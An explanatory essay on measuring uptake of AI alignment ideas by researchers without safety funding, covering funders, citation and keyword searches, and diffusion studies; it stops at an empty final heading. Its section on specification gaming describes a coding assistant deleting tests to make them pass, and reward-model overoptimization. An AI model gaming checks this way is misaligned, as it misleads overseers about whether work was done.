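# Measuring the uptake of AI alignment ideas by researchers without safety funding

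## The ideas, the funders and the records

AI alignment is the part of artificial intelligence research that works on "steering advanced AI systems to reliably act as we intend them to", as the UK government put it in a February 2026 press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It belongs to a wider field, AI safety, which has no agreed boundaries. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts as safety research anything focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability and robustness to unusual inputs, as well as alignment.

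For most of its history, alignment research depended on grants from a few philanthropic safety funders, such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Grants produce papers whether or not other machine learning researchers find the ideas useful, so a rising count of alignment papers cannot show whether they do. A better sign is uptake by academic groups that safety funders do not pay, meaning that these groups use an idea in their own work rather than just mention it.

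### The ideas

Developers have trained most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training nudges the chatbot toward the answers that scored well. Developers use a reward model for this because people could not read that many answers.

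A reward model only approximates human judgment, so training an AI system too hard against it can keep raising the score while true quality falls. This is called reward-model overoptimization. The same thing can happen to a student who practices for an essay exam with grading software. Suppose the software learned from a few hundred essays that teachers had marked, and it gives credit for length because the good ones tended to be long. For some weeks the student's scores and writing improve together. Then the student discovers padding, and the scores keep rising while the essays get worse.

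Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means meeting the literal terms of an objective without doing what its designer intended. For example, a programming assistant told to make every test pass can delete the tests. The objective can be a written rule, a game score or a set of tests, whereas in overoptimization it is always a reward model. Researchers do not cleanly separate the two terms, so a search for one will also return papers about the other.

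Sparse autoencoders belong to a different line of work, which tries to see what goes on inside a neural network. At any moment, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, few of which mean anything to a reader on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this activity as a few active features out of many, so that people can inspect them. A trained listener does something similar when they hear a piano chord as one tangled sound wave and write it down as three keys out of 88. Unlike piano keys, the features don't come with names, so researchers have to work out what each one stands for, usually by looking at the text that makes it active.

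### The funders

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It was the dominant funder of AI safety research from the mid-2010s. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Long-Term Future Fund followed in 2017 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Jaan Tallinn's money, in 2019. Almost nobody else funded this research until about 2023.

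One author's tally of publicly recorded grants up to mid-2026 gives a first idea of each funder's share. Its itemized grants, each a single sum to one recipient, come to about $764 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for $176.8 million of that, the UK's AI Security Institute for about $159 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $144 million. The tally also records annual totals, which cover everything a funder gave to the field in a year and so already include the individual grants. Open Philanthropy's annual totals come to about $304.5 million, and adding them to its itemized grants would count much of the money twice.

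One person compiled this tally, and its totals are lower than those on the funders' own pages. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on course for 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about twice what the tally itemizes for the funder's whole history. Part of the gap arises because a commitment can cover several years of payments and because fieldbuilding includes much besides research. Missing data accounts for another part. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public grants database omits the funder's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution. A research group's absence from that database therefore doesn't show that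 the group had no grant.

The tally is much closer for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund lists about $216 million to date on its homepage, including $64 million from its 2026 round, which the tally does not include. Without that round, the fund's total is about $152 million, compared with $144 million in the tally.

The British figure of $159 million is harder to interpret because it combines two sums. The larger is the £100 million that the government announced in 2023 for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave the taskforce the job of accelerating the country's own capability in large AI models, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* added that it would lead safety research. The money was therefore a start-up budget for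 both capability and safety work, not a grant to alignment researchers. The smaller sum is the Alignment Project, a fund of about £27 million for some 60 research projects. The AI Security Institute describes the fund's backers as a coalition of government, industry and philanthropic funders; OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other supporters include Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. Both parts of the $159 million therefore overstate what the British state gave to alignment research. The total also leaves out the institute's running costs, which the AI Security Institute puts at £66 million per financial year, and the further £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

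National institutes appear to have become a substantial second source of money from 2023, while philanthropy stayed the largest. The tally's author concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around that time, but Coefficient Giving's figures make that hard to accept. Its commitments for 2025 alone exceed the roughly $339 million that the tally records from eight government bodies over all years. Adding the missing British running costs would not close the gap once the 2026 commitments are included.

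Companies became funders at about the same time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, set up a safety fund of a little over $10 million in October 2023. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing time that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Manifund noted that by November the foundation had still not published a list of recipients, so nobody can use one to trace researchers' ties to this money.

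Trace, a grants database that Manifund opened in August 2026, is a better tool than the tally for looking up a particular group. *Announcing Trace* reported $2.8 billion in AI safety funding from over 700 funders, and by November the total had reached $3.5 billion, more than four times the tally's. Trace's totals are also rough. Manifund warns that an AI assigned most of the topic labels and that some funders' totals are guesses.

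A group without a philanthropic funder can no longer be assumed to have no safety funding, because it may now have a government or company grant for the same work. A grant from a pooled scheme such as the Alignment Project may also include philanthropic money. A search for current funder names alone will miss most of the older grants, because some funders have been renamed or replaced. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, and in August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund closed and the Transformative AI Fund replaced it.

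### The records

Papers contain three kinds of evidence for measuring uptake, the first of which is citations. A citation database can list every paper it has recorded as citing a founding paper, with dates, which makes it the easiest way to find candidates for uptake. A citation shows that the authors knew of the earlier work, or at least wanted to mention it, but not whether they used it. Citation counts also miss some uptake, because authors stop citing the origin of a method once everyone knows it.

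The funding acknowledgment, usually a few lines near the end of a paper, lists who paid for the work. It is the most direct evidence of a tie to a safety funder. If it lists no safety funder, that is much weaker evidence that no tie exists, because authors forget grants, leave out a student's fellowship, or name a university center without naming its donors.

An author's affiliation, the institution listed under a paper's title, separates universities from companies and independent safety organizations. That distinction is necessary because the measurement concerns academic groups. But an affiliation can be misleading about funding. The University of California, Berkeley houses both the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy backed with $5.6 million in 2016, and many machine learning groups with no connection to that center. An author from the center or one of these groups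 may list only the university.

It helps to record a paper's topic, affiliations and funding separately, because they are used to answer different questions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 survey of 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences, first used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract. These are enough to guess a paper's topic, but abstracts seldom name a funder, so a separate pass searched the full text of the safety papers for the organizations, programs and funders behind them. It kept affiliations and acknowledgments apart so that later users of the data can distinguish a paper with a safety organization among its affiliations from one that only acknowledges a grant from such an organization.

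Any such search will flag some items wrongly and miss others it should have flagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct items that the search flagged. Suppose 100 academic groups use an alignment idea and 40 of them have a tie to a safety funder. A search of acknowledgments flags 25 groups as tied, and 20 of those flags are right. Precision is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and recall is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The search leaves 75 groups looking untied when the true number is 60, so it overstates independent uptake by a quarter. In the search for ties, low recall is a more serious problem than low precision, because every missed tie makes an idea look more independent than it is.

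Published counts do not always report both precision (the share of flagged papers that are about safety) and recall (the share of safety papers that are flagged). To build its classifier of safety papers, ETO wrote simple labeling rules, many based on keywords, tested them against articles that analysts had labeled by hand, and kept the rules with at least 74% precision. At that threshold, a rule may be wrong about one in four of the papers it flags. The figure applies to the rules, not the finished classifier, and does not measure how many safety papers the rules missed. ETO asks readers to treat its totals as estimates.

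### The question

The aim is to learn from these records how many of the academic groups that use a given alignment idea have no tie to a safety funder, and whether that number is growing faster than machine learning as a whole.

The unit of counting is the group, so one laboratory with ten papers does not count as ten adopters. The group must use the idea, and a citation alone does not establish that. "No tie" rules out both direct ties, such as a grant, fellowship or salary from a safety funder, and indirect ones, such as donated computing time or a co-author whom a safety funder pays. A group counts as untied if a stated search found neither kind. The search must be stated because a careless search finds more untied groups than a careful one, as the example of the 100 groups shows.

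The comparison with machine learning as a whole accounts for the field's growth. If the number of active academic groups and the number of untied groups using sparse autoencoders both double over some period, the method's share has stayed the same.

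## What adoption by unfunded researchers can and cannot show

Counting groups without safety funding is worthwhile only if we can learn something about an idea from their choices that we can't learn from funded work. Arguably we can, because safety funding produces posts, papers and conferences whether or not an idea is any good. A group without that funding has to spend its own limited time on the idea instead of on other things it could try. If it adopts the idea anyway, it probably expects to benefit, so its adoption is some evidence that the idea is useful.

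"Unfunded" does not mean poor in this argument. An untied group may have a large government grant or a contract with a company.

The strength of adoption as evidence that a method is useful depends on the ratio between how often researchers would adopt it if it were useful and how often they would if it weren't. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new method has a 50% chance of being useful. Ten groups with safety funding would publish on it 90% of the time if it were useful and 80% of the time if it weren't. Seeing them publish raises the chance that it is useful to only 53%, because they would probably have published anyway. Ten groups without safety funding would adopt it 60% of the time if it were useful and 20% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of three to one. Seeing them adopt it raises the chance to 75%. Anything that also leads these groups to adopt useless methods brings the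 ratio closer to one and weakens the evidence. If a free software package raised their rates to 70% and 50%, the same ten adoptions would raise the chance to only 58%.

### What money buys and what time costs

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how scientists respond to grants for particular topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of funding to get a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic. This supports the claim that a group gives up something real when it changes direction without a grant.

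If grants seldom convert researchers, many people who hold alignment grants probably wanted to do this work already. Their choice of topic is therefore also evidence about the idea, though weaker evidence than the same choice by researchers with no tie to a safety funder.

Changing direction hurts researchers' prospects even at the start of a career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that people who apply to doctoral programs outside their old discipline do worse in admissions, before they have any reputation to lose. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to have an exceptional publication record. A letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty. This complicates the search for ties to safety funding, because a letter from a professor with such funding could make it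 much easier for a student to enter alignment research but would not appear in a funding acknowledgment.

Most uptake takes far less effort than changing disciplines. A machine learning group that already studies language models can download a sparse autoencoder and add one experiment to a paper it was writing anyway. The argument from scarce time has little force when a group spends an afternoon on an idea, though it is strong when the group commits years of a doctoral student's work.

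### Evidence from other sciences

Whether adoption indicates usefulness is harder to check, because that requires knowing how ideas turned out. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) examined whether ideas that stay within a small circle of scientists are more likely to lose their following suddenly. They followed 28,504 biomedical subfields, containing about 1.9 million papers in total, up to 2019. Each subfield consists of one paper by an eminent scientist and the papers the PubMed database lists as similar to it.

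To measure how far a subfield's ideas had spread, Kang and colleagues trained a model that places every paper in a "social space", where papers are close together if their authors write together or share collaborators. A second space groups papers by topic. For each subfield and year, they averaged the distance between the subfield's papers and the papers that had recently cited them. A subfield's social score is low if most of its citations come from its own authors and their collaborators, and high if most come from strangers.

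To identify collapses, they compared each subfield's citations in one year with its citations two years earlier and scaled the change by the subfield's usual ups and downs. They then pooled the changes from all subfields and counted a drop as a collapse if it was in the lowest 0.5% and the subfield's scaled changes in later years were also negative on average. By this definition, 4,480 subfields (15.7%) collapsed. The share is much higher than 0.5% because each subfield had many yearly changes and needed only one qualifying drop to count as collapsed.

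Twenty years after the starting paper, 9.1% of the most widely diffused tenth of subfields had collapsed, compared with 22.5% of the least diffused tenth and 13.7% of the subfields in between. Collapse was therefore about two and a half times as common in the least diffused tenth as in the most diffused.

These groups may differ in other ways, so Kang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for factors including a subfield's age, size, growth and citations. In this model, a fall in social diffusion from one standard deviation above the average to one below was associated with a 74% rise in the odds of collapse (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%). The odds are the probability of collapse divided by the probability of no collapse. The model's coefficient for social distance is −0.277 per standard deviation, so a fall of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by e^(2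 × 0.277), or 1.74. Collapse is rare, so the absolute increase is small. For example, a 74% rise in the odds would raise a subfield's chance of collapsing in a given year from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

The same fall in topical distance multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. Kang and colleagues suggest why social distance predicts collapse better. An idea confined to one topic may still be sound, just as a breast cancer treatment can work without being relevant to heart disease. But scientists who work closely together share assumptions, methods and equipment, and outsiders who lack these may fail to get the same results. For alignment, this suggests that a count of uptake should give more weight to who uses an idea than to how many topics it has reached.

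Kang and colleagues compared two papers to illustrate the difference. In 2002 Piero Anversa's group published evidence that the heart contains stem cells that might repair its muscle after a heart attack. By the end of 2019 the paper had 887 citations, 55.4% of them from its first five years. Its later citations came from no further away, socially or scientifically, than its early ones. Other laboratories could not reproduce the group's early findings, and in 2018 Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of false or fabricated data.

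The second paper, from 2000, helped to found cancer immunotherapy, which treats tumors by releasing the brakes on the immune system. Tasuku Honjo, one of the scientists behind this work, shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Only 11.6% of the paper's 2,469 citations came in its first five years. Over time, the papers that cited it came from increasingly distant teams and topics: the correlation between a citing paper's social distance and the years since publication was 0.47, against 0.005 for the heart paper. The pair illustrates the measure but doesn't test it, because Kang and colleagues chose both papers knowing what had become of them, and one case involves fraud.

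Their funding results fit the argument's starting point. Subfields were more likely to collapse if a larger share of NIH funding went to the collaborators of eminent scientists. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields acknowledged new grants after the collapse, with a median of six by the end of 2019. Grants can evidently keep a subfield publishing after most other researchers have lost interest.

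Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*, studied growth instead of collapse, and tracked phrases instead of citations. They extracted 56,540 phrases that first appeared in 1993 or later, such as "dark energy", from the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles across all sciences. For each phrase and year, they calculated what share of all possible pairs of authors using the phrase had written together in the past ten years, and counted the articles that used the phrase in the following year.

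Ideas spread further when fewer of their authors were connected to each other. A rise of one standard deviation in the share of connected author pairs, for example from 20% to 46%, was associated with 15% fewer articles in the following year. How consistently authors linked an idea to the same established ideas was a stronger predictor, with a rise of one standard deviation associated with 53% more articles. Alignment terms that change meaning from paper to paper may spread slowly for this reason alone.

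Part of the 15% may reflect an idea's popularity rather than the independence of the authors who use it, because the share of connected pairs tends to fall as an idea becomes popular. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "gene ontology", a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do. In 1999, the 11 authors using the phrase had all worked together, so the share was 100%. By 2016, there were 6,154 authors, forming about 19 million possible pairs, and the share was 0.09%, even though each author still had five or six collaborators in the group on average. Ideas that are popular in one year tend to be popular in the next, and the main model doesn't include the number of articles that already use the phrase. Kang and colleagues' result is firmer on this point because their model accounts for a subfield's size and citations.

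A fall of one standard deviation in connectedness went with about one extra article a year in an idea's first seven years, and more than 15 after two decades. An alignment idea that is only a few years old has had little time to show this pattern, so a narrow circle of users is not yet a bad sign. Kang and colleagues also note that small, dense networks may be crucial for starting risky projects.

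Even lasting popularity does not show that an idea is true. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, checked published claims that a certain drug raises or lowers the activity of a certain gene against the results of a large program of automated experiments. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiments found an effect in the same direction. Among claims with many supporting papers, those from decentralized communities had about a 45% higher predicted probability of replicating than those from centralized ones. When all the support came from a single centralized community, a claim with many papers was about as likely to replicate as a claim with one. Agreement also comes more easily within such a community. Papers that shared authors agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with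 88.9% for papers by separate teams.

This is the best evidence that independent groups add something that more papers from the same circle do not. But every team in that study had tested the claim itself in an experiment. A machine learning group that uses an alignment method for its own purposes may never test whether the method does what its inventors believe it does.

### How far the evidence carries over

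All three studies are correlational. This matters less here than it would in evaluating a policy, because counting unconnected groups that adopt an idea only requires adoption to indicate usefulness, not to cause it. But adoption could stop indicating usefulness if funders made it a target. A safety funder that gave workshops and free software to as many unconnected laboratories as possible would gain an idea more users without improving the idea.

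None of these studies is about AI. In a companion post also called *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Kang and colleagues call work beyond biomedicine a natural next step. Biomedical subfields rise and fall over decades, while machine learning methods can do so within a few years. A machine learning group can also often check a result by running someone else's code.

Social distance is also a poor proxy for independent funding. Two laboratories that have never shared an author may have the same funder. The teams that the Alignment Project supports, for example, could appear unconnected on a map of co-authors. Conversely, someone who once wrote a paper with a funded researcher may have no safety funding today. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues sorted an idea's adopters by who funded them, so their results support the value of adoption by socially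 distant researchers, and only indirectly the value of adoption by unfunded ones.

### Other reasons why ideas spread

Companies can create demand for an idea without help from safety funders. For example, reward-model overoptimization makes their chatbots worse, so an academic group may study it because companies hire people who understand it. The idea is then useful for building better products, but that doesn't show it will help keep more advanced systems under control.

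Free tools make uptake easy. If a safety funder paid for a public software package, every group that downloads it receives a small subsidy that won't appear in a search for grants and fellowships. The group still had to think the tool was worth trying, but trying it may have taken very little effort.

Researchers also follow fashion. UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis* describes a study in which Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that papers that replicated had 153 fewer citations than papers that failed to. They suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to results they find interesting. Citations then fall only modestly after a failed replication is published. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the published failure was associated with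 an average citation decline of 14%.

Citations may be a better sign of reproducibility in computational fields. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* compared computer models of biological processes from 2013 to 2020 and found that the reproducible ones had 3.4 more citations on average, or about 30% more. This may be because people who want to build on a model have to run it, and so find out whether it works. If so, machine learning should resemble systems biology more than psychology, at least when groups use a method rather than just cite it.

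An idea can be useful without being true. A group may find a sparse autoencoder useful for exploring a language model even if its features aren't the ones the model relies on. Researchers have both adopted sparse autoencoders and published negative results on them, and we can't tell which side is right by counting adopters.

Lack of uptake is weaker evidence against an idea than uptake is for it, because good ideas can fail to spread. In *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, Berkes and Gaetani (2026) traced new biomedical concepts by comparing the abstracts that introduced them with the abstracts that later adopted them. Concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less broadly than concepts from 1980. Technical language accounted for part of the decline, as concepts spread further when their authors introduced them in common words. An alignment idea that groups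 without safety funding ignore may be useless, or its authors may have described it in language that few outsiders understand.

### What would count against the argument

If the argument is right, ideas used by many researchers without safety funding should stay in use longer and do better in independent tests than equally popular ideas used only by funded groups. Someone could test this on alignment ideas from, for example, 2016 to 2020 by recording who was using each idea a few years after it appeared, then checking whether researchers still use it and whether independent tests support it. If the share of users without safety funding made no difference, the argument would fail for alignment research, even if it holds in biomedicine.

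For a single idea, the timing of uptake is more informative. If use by groups without safety funding jumped when a free package came out and dropped when its maintainers abandoned it, regardless of what anyone found with it in the meantime, convenience would explain the uptake better than usefulness. It would also be a bad sign if most groups tried the idea once and never returned to it, or kept using it at the same rate after strong negative results. Comparing the idea with similar methods that have no link to safety research can separate some of these explanations.

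If each more careful search finds safety funding behind more of the groups that seemed to have none, the idea may have few independent users, and the original count mostly reflected missing funding records.

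## Defining an idea so that its spread can be counted

Careful researchers can disagree about which papers concern AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, divided conference papers into safety and ethics, and Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, later sorted many of the same papers under a narrower definition of safety. Of the 1,882 shared papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, Silva classified only 27.3% that way. Nearly a third went into a class for reliability and explanation, and another third into ordinary machine learning. Both studies used language models to sort the papers, but the choice of model was not the main reason for the gap. When Silva gave a second model the same definitions, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to either safety or ethics.

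A count of uptake therefore depends heavily on its definition, and it needs a definition of one idea, not of a whole field.

### Writing the definition

The definition should state in one sentence what researchers must do to count as using the idea. For RLHF, it could be "The researchers train an AI system against a reward model that learned from people's choices between outputs." This definition leaves out motives because researchers without safety funding often have different motives from safety researchers.

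Definitions of the safety field often include motives. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of 383 papers, excluded any paper whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. ETO considers an article less likely to be safety research if it stresses performance gains on benchmarks. These rules make sense for describing a field, but in a count of uptake they would exclude a group that borrows an alignment method to build a better translation system, even though the count is meant to find such independent users.

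A one-sentence definition won't settle every case, so it needs a few written rules for borderline papers. ETO's analysts labeled articles with a draft of their definition and revised it over several rounds. One resulting rule is that a short impact assessment is not enough to make an otherwise irrelevant article count.

The next step is to name the founding works, the papers that introduced the idea in the form the sentence describes. For RLHF, the main one is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A founding work should contain a single idea if possible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a poor choice because it set out five problems, including reward hacking and safe exploration, and a citation doesn't show which one the citing authors had in mind. Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Will This Idea Spread Beyond Academia?*, avoided this problem by tracking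 phrases instead of documents.

The search terms also need to include an idea's synonyms and older names. Researchers called part of RLHF "reward modeling" before the abbreviation caught on. The person who compiled the $764 million grants tally also counted papers on the preprint server arXiv and found hardly any on "agent foundations" before 2024. Researchers had worked on that topic, the mathematical theory of idealized agents, since about 2013, but the term is newer. A search that omits older names misses early papers, so the count starts too late and then rises too steeply.

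The definition also depends on whether the idea began in alignment research or alignment researchers borrowed it. Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "Goodhart's law", the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The law comes from economics, and a paper about it in school testing may not draw on alignment research at all. For a borrowed idea, the definition has to include what alignment researchers added. One quick check is to run the finished search on the years before the founding work. Any papers it returns use the older meaning, and similar papers will probably keep appearing in later years.

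RLHF can be counted as an alignment idea, although parts of it came from other fields. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces the method's origins partly to economics and philosophy. But *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course says preferences became central to it because the alignment community wanted to optimize for complicated objectives such as human values.

### Drafting and testing the search

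The first draft of the search should be broad, because a reader can later remove wrong papers but not add ones the search missed. Silva told the model to keep doubtful papers, then removed 31% of the safety candidates on a closer second reading.

Once the wording is final, the same search has to cover every year. The tally's author kept adding synonyms and fields to the keyword queries, and warns that much of the apparent jump in papers came from these wider queries.

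To measure precision, someone draws a random sample from the search results and checks each paper against the definition. If 80 out of 100 papers fit, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 71% to 87%. Few published searches report such an interval, but *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026) does. People confirmed 24 of the 31 papers that a language model had flagged, which gives a precision of 77% with an interval from 60% to 89%.

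The sample used to estimate precision has to come from the search's own results. Roytburg and Miller instead tested their 114 safety keywords on 225 papers chosen in equal numbers from safety, ethics and unrelated work. The keywords found 68 of the 75 safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41.3%. That rate can't have held in the full collection, where the safety and ethics keywords together flagged under 12% of 102,329 papers. When a language model read the flagged papers, it kept 54% of them. The share was 97% at a conference on fairness and accountability, but 35% in a large archive of language-processing papers. Precision can evidently vary widely between venues, so it is safer to sample each type of venue separately.

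Measuring recall requires a list of papers already known to use the idea, drawn from different sources than the search terms. Roytburg and Miller took their test papers from the same surveys that supplied their keywords, so their 91% recall is probably too high. For a count of uptake, the list should also include papers from other fields, because a search can find nearly every paper by alignment researchers and still miss most of those by outsiders. If the list is short, recall remains uncertain even when the search finds every paper on it. In the review of code-generation research, the model found all 24 relevant papers, but the confidence interval for recall extended down to 86%, which would mean missing one paper in seven.

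### Searching by keyword

Keyword searches are easy to run and repeat, but common words can make them count unrelated papers. In its first stage, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) labeled a paper on generative AI as "AI safety & reliability" if its title or abstract contained any word from a list that included "control", "evaluation" and "testing". Almost any experimental paper could contain one of these words.

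The tally's author had the same trouble with "interpretability", which caught nearly all of general machine learning. Dropping the bare word and keeping narrower terms, such as "mechanistic interpretability" and "sparse autoencoders", cut the count severalfold. The author also removed "truthfulness" from the overall total because it mostly returned ordinary work on factual errors. The remaining queries gave these numbers of papers:

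| Year | Interpretability (narrow query) | RLHF and related methods | All safety phrases, each paper counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 25 | 351 |
| 2022 | 81 | 43 | 427 |
| 2023 | 125 | 275 | 890 |
| 2024 | 257 | 1,010 | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 657 | 1,777 | 3,813 |

The interpretability count rose 9.5-fold in four years, roughly keeping pace with the safety literature, where the count for all safety phrases rose almost 11-fold. Neither count shows who wrote the papers.

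These queries covered only titles and abstracts. A group that uses a sparse autoencoder for one experiment in a paper about something else may not mention it in either. Searching the full text would find such a paper, but also many that mention the method only when reviewing earlier work.

### Searching by citation

A citation search can find researchers who use an idea under a different name. In 2026 a newcomer to AI safety used this approach to build a database of the field, starting with about 350 seed papers from existing reading lists and from Claude, Anthropic's language model. The newcomer then collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of the seed papers and kept about 3,000 that Claude confidently classified as AI safety.

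Requiring three citations to safety papers screens out authors who cite one in passing, but it also screens out most researchers outside the safety field. A paper from within the field discusses a lot of earlier safety work and easily reaches three. A biology group that applies a sparse autoencoder to a protein model may cite only the safety paper it learned the method from.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 papers from inside the field cite an average of six seed papers each, and 100 from outside cite an average of one, with both counts following a Poisson distribution. A search that requires at least three of these citations would find about 94 of the inside papers but only 8 of the outside ones, so the idea would seem to have almost no independent users. Requiring only one citation would find nearly all the inside papers and about 63 of the outside ones. This rule is clearly better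 for measuring uptake, although it means reading many more irrelevant papers.

The three-citation rule can also exaggerate growth. The database's builder suspects that the database is missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular. One likely reason is that fewer seed papers existed then, so fewer papers could cite three of them.

Citation databases also have gaps. The builder's approach favored papers on arXiv, and at first it missed everything in Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability research, and two papers from the website of Anthropic's interpretability team. For methods that spread through software, adding the main software package and the most popular tutorial to the founding works helps, because outsiders may cite these instead of the original paper.

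### Having a language model read the abstracts

A language model can use context that a keyword search can't. For example, "alignment" in a paper on medical scans usually means lining up two images, and Silva chose a model over keywords because of such cases. But the model's output depends on the question in its prompt, which may be the wrong question for counting uptake.

Roytburg and Miller told their model to judge a paper's main topic and to reject papers that merely apply AI to another domain. The paper from the biology group with the protein model would be rejected on both grounds. Silva's second reading likewise removed papers in which safety was only a side note. To measure uptake, the model should be told to check whether the authors use the method, whatever the paper is about. Abstracts often leave this out, so the model needs at least the methods section.

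Agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right. Silva's models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note in a paper. But most papers passed this test, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. One author then checked the papers the models disagreed on, but this can't reveal mistakes that both models made. A better check would also include a random sample of the papers they agreed on.

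It makes sense to combine the approaches by collecting every paper that matches a keyword or cites a founding work, then using a model to check each paper's full text against the definition. The hand checks for precision and recall should cover the whole process, including the collection step.

### When a word changes its meaning

A search for "alignment" can return papers about different ideas depending on when they were written, because the word's meaning has changed. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), the word usually meant linking corresponding elements in older language research, such as the words of a Chinese sentence and its English translation. It now refers more broadly to making a model's outputs match human expectations.

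Even in that newer use, researchers have meant many things by "alignment". Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, list definitions based on people's goals, preferences, intentions and values, and some that extend to preventing catastrophes in the far future. They also explain that the meaning narrows in practice because developers can't train a model on "human values" in the abstract. Developers need data, so they ask people which of several outputs is better or have them rate qualities such as honesty.

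Researchers then began to define alignment by the preference data used to train for it. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) notes that technical work typically reduces alignment to narrow proxies such as reward modeling and preference learning. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes alignment as adjusting a model until its implicit preferences are consistent with the preference signals in a dataset. By that description, a company that trains a chatbot to prefer shorter answers is doing alignment.

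Other terms have changed in similar ways. Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, describe how researchers have kept the term "language models" while the systems it refers to have changed. *Tracing the Development of the Virtual Particle Concept Using Semantic Change Detection* (2024) distinguishes a change in a word's dominant meaning from a change in how many meanings it has at once. "Alignment" has several meanings at once, so a count can't separate them by starting in a particular year, as it could if one meaning had replaced another.

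A workable rule is to keep the original definition fixed and count meanings instead of words. For each year, someone draws a random sample of the search results, labels each paper by the meaning its authors intend, and multiplies the year's total by the share that matches the definition. Suppose a search for "alignment" returns 1,000 papers in 2021 and 4,000 in 2025, and the matching share falls from 40% to 15%. The number of papers using the idea has then risen by only 50%, from 400 to 600, while the number using the word has quadrupled.

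### Whether RLHF still counts

The number of papers matching the RLHF query rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase. Over this period the method became routine. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents it as the dominant method in one of several ordinary stages of training a language model. Many people who use it to improve a chatbot's style have probably never thought about how to control more advanced systems, so their papers may not show uptake of an alignment idea.

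Papers that use RLHF count as uptake if the definition describes an action, as the one-sentence definition of RLHF does. Excluding a method because it has become popular would leave only the ideas that never caught on. But these papers show uptake of the method, not of the concerns that led alignment researchers to develop it. Measuring interest in those concerns requires a second definition, such as studying how a system trained on human feedback can come to behave in ways people don't want, and the result should be reported separately.

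The definition also lowers the count because it excludes direct preference optimization (DPO), which the query included. DPO is a descendant of RLHF that trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Researchers introduced it in 2023, when the count jumped from 43 to 275, although ChatGPT's release in late 2022 probably contributed more to that jump. Reporting descendants separately shows an idea's influence without overstating its use.

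Authors stop citing the origin of a method once it becomes routine, which sociologists of science call obliteration by incorporation. A citation search therefore misses the most users when the method is most popular. Researchers can detect this by checking what share of the papers known to use the method cite a founding work each year. If that share falls sharply, citation counts for later years can't be compared with earlier ones.

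New use of a routine method is also weaker evidence of its value, because a group may adopt it simply as the default. For RLHF, the most informative adopters without safety funding are probably those who adopted it before 2023, when the query returned only a few dozen papers a year.

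## Telling real use from passing mention

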